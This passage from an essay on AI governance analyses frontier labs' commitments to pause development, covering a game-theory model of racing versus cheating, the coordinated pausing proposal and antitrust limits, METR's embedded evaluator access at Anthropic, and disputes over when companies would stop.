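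Companies could use perplexity as a common measure only if they all used the same test text and kept it out of their training data. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A model could then pass a dangerous level of ability while its perplexity barely changed, so companies would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

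For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safeguards to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It did not say where that threshold should be, who would enforce it or when it would take effect. Altman described the plan in a post on X as "a high-level idea", and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him as adding that the details would matter a lot.

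OpenAI said it wanted common standards because it had paused in September at "a real competitive cost" and was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable rules. Karnofsky had made the same complaint when Anthropic withdrew its promise.

### Why companies that prefer to slow down may still race

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers, Elm and Fir, each choose whether to slow down or race over some period, perhaps a year.

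| | Fir slows | Fir races |
|---|---|---|
| **Elm slows** | 3 each | Elm 0, Fir 4 |
| **Elm races** | Elm 4, Fir 0 | 2 each |

Both companies would rather slow down together, which gives each 3, than race together, which gives each 2. But Elm does better by racing whatever Fir does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Fir slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if Fir races. Fir faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, even if neither is reckless or insincere.

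Now suppose each promises to slow down for as long as the other does. If Fir could see at once that Elm was racing, Elm would gain nothing by cheating, because Fir would start racing too and both would get 2. In practice, cheating might stay hidden for a while. Let *f* be the share of the period for which it does. Elm earns at the rate of 4 until Fir finds out and at the rate of 2 afterwards:

4*f* + 2(1 − *f*) = 2 + 2*f*

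A company that slows down honestly earns 3, so cheating is better only if 2 + 2*f* is more than 3, which happens when the cheating stays hidden for more than half the time (*f* > 1/2). Over a year, a company would gain by cheating if it were caught after nine months (3.5) but lose if it were caught after three (2.5).

Each company also has to consider whether the other will cheat. If Fir cheats while Elm keeps its word, Elm earns nothing until it finds out and then earns at the rate of 2, for a total of 2 − 2*f*. Let *q* be Elm's estimate of the chance that Fir is already cheating. Elm does better by keeping its word only if *q* is below 1 − 2*f*. If cheating would be detected after three months (*f* = 0.25), Elm can tolerate a chance of up to 50% that Fir is dishonest. If detection would take nearly five months (*f* = 0.4), Elm can tolerate only 20%. Faster detection therefore discourages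 cheating and also lets honest companies cooperate with rivals they don't fully trust.

Embedded evaluators could help mainly by noticing a breach quickly and telling the other company. They would not need the power to stop a training run to do this.

The example assumes that a cheater loses its advantage once the deal ends, but recursive self-improvement could make that advantage last. Suppose Elm's secret head start let it earn 3 after discovery instead of 2. Cheating would then earn Elm 4*f* + 3(1 − *f*), or 3 + *f*, which is more than honest slowing would, however quickly Fir finds out. An agreement would need to begin before a few months' lead could become permanent, or carry some penalty besides the rival's return to racing. It would also need to include every developer close enough to take the lead.

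### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

Researchers had proposed a scheme of this kind before any of the companies' frameworks had been tested. *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, sets out five steps. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developer that found the danger then investigates it and adds safeguards. Everyone resumes only after reaching a safety threshold.

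A pause would cover training, release and the publication of related research, and developers would restrict access to similar models already on sale. This is much broader than Anthropic's promise at the time, which let customers keep using models that had passed their tests. The largest difference is that one company's result would require its rivals to pause too, so the company that reported a danger would not fall behind. That would remove much of the pressure Karnofsky later described at Anthropic to find its models safe.

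Alaga and Schuett compared four versions.

| Version | How developers would be bound | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with financial penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor, which tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Law and fines | A regulator |

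They thought a mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. They also saw how companies might abuse the scheme. A leader could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, or a company that had fallen behind could do so to catch up. A developer could also break a contract and pay the penalty, as Alder might.

Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. EU law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back better models, customers would have less to choose from and both companies would face less competition. The companies could argue that their agreement serves the public good, but American courts may reject that defence.

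Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust lawyers, suggested ways to reduce the problem. Companies could make their promises independently, without discussing them, and an auditor could report failed tests so that competitors never exchanged sensitive information. Governments could also grant an exemption, as they have in other industries. Independent promises are the easiest to arrange, but they leave each company unsure what the other will do, and that uncertainty makes Elm and Fir race.

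A law would avoid the problem because the companies would not be making an agreement with each other. In November, Amodei called for legislation requiring the waiting period, risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted the government to block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, he was asking the government to impose a similar rule on every frontier developer. This fits the company's explanation that it objected only to pausing alone.

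Anthropic asked for considerably less in its private lobbying than it does in its public proposal. In October, as Tech Trenches describes, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules, though Anthropic soon said it would revise that part, and Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further in most areas. The company may have drafted what it thought Congress would pass.

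Mowshowitz supports much of the November proposal but doubts that it would constrain companies much. The leading companies already test their models before release, and he does not know how to write a requirement for risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't satisfy with a document that has no substance. The proposal's effect would depend on who could reject a report and what would happen after a rejection.

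### What access the evaluators have received

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

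Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has set up three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval but with possible redactions |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | The same as at the second level |

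In October, METR was the only organisation at the third level, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was at the first. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow, predefined categories. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

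These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The right to dispute a redaction matters because readers would otherwise take the reviewers' silence as approval.

The arrangement still has gaps as a way to detect a broken promise to slow down. Anthropic regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If the redaction categories cover the size and timing of training runs, METR could see that a run had started early but be unable to tell OpenAI or the public enough to act on. Tech Trenches says that when METR reported in November on the speed of Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

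METR is also not the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett had in mind. The six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the evaluators can warn a team at a competitor only by publishing the warning. They also cannot order Anthropic to pause or stay paused.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks get whole teams of examiners, and he expected the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

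Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but thought that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. But six people may be enough to check the specific promises made in November. They would not need to audit everything to find out whether a pretraining run began before January, or whether researchers used a new model during its first 14 days. So METR's presence weakens the complaint that nobody outside the company could check the delay, provided that Anthropic lets METR report what it finds.

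### "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop"

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that building it safely is possible. He added in brackets after the last point, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

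This promise is broader than the one Anthropic withdrew, because it has no exception for competitors, but it is also far less definite. In 2023, Anthropic named capabilities, tests and safeguards, so outsiders could argue about whether the condition for a pause had arisen. The new condition is a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe. Amodei named no evidence that would change their minds, and nobody else can establish whether they have changed their minds. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice and stop if it can't.

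OpenAI's closing pledge has the same weakness. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, but they did not say how they would recognise that they were about to surrender it.

Lifland thinks the condition for stopping has already been met, while Amodei has seen the same models and incidents and thinks it has not. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would have companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

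Lifland also doubts that capability thresholds are currently the right way to control the pace. Because the science of risk assessment is immature, he expects unavoidable disputes about whether a model is safe enough. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit would slow harmless work along with dangerous work, but inspectors could check how much computing power a company uses more easily than whether a safeguard is adequate.

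Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, a question the writer Scott Alexander had asked. Universal participation would remove only one of Amodei's three objections, the danger that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first. If he answered yes, competition would be the obstacle to Anthropic stopping, and better verification and a treaty could remove it. If he answered no, Anthropic would want to continue even if all its rivals stopped, and its willingness to pause would depend entirely on a judgement about safety for which it has published no test.
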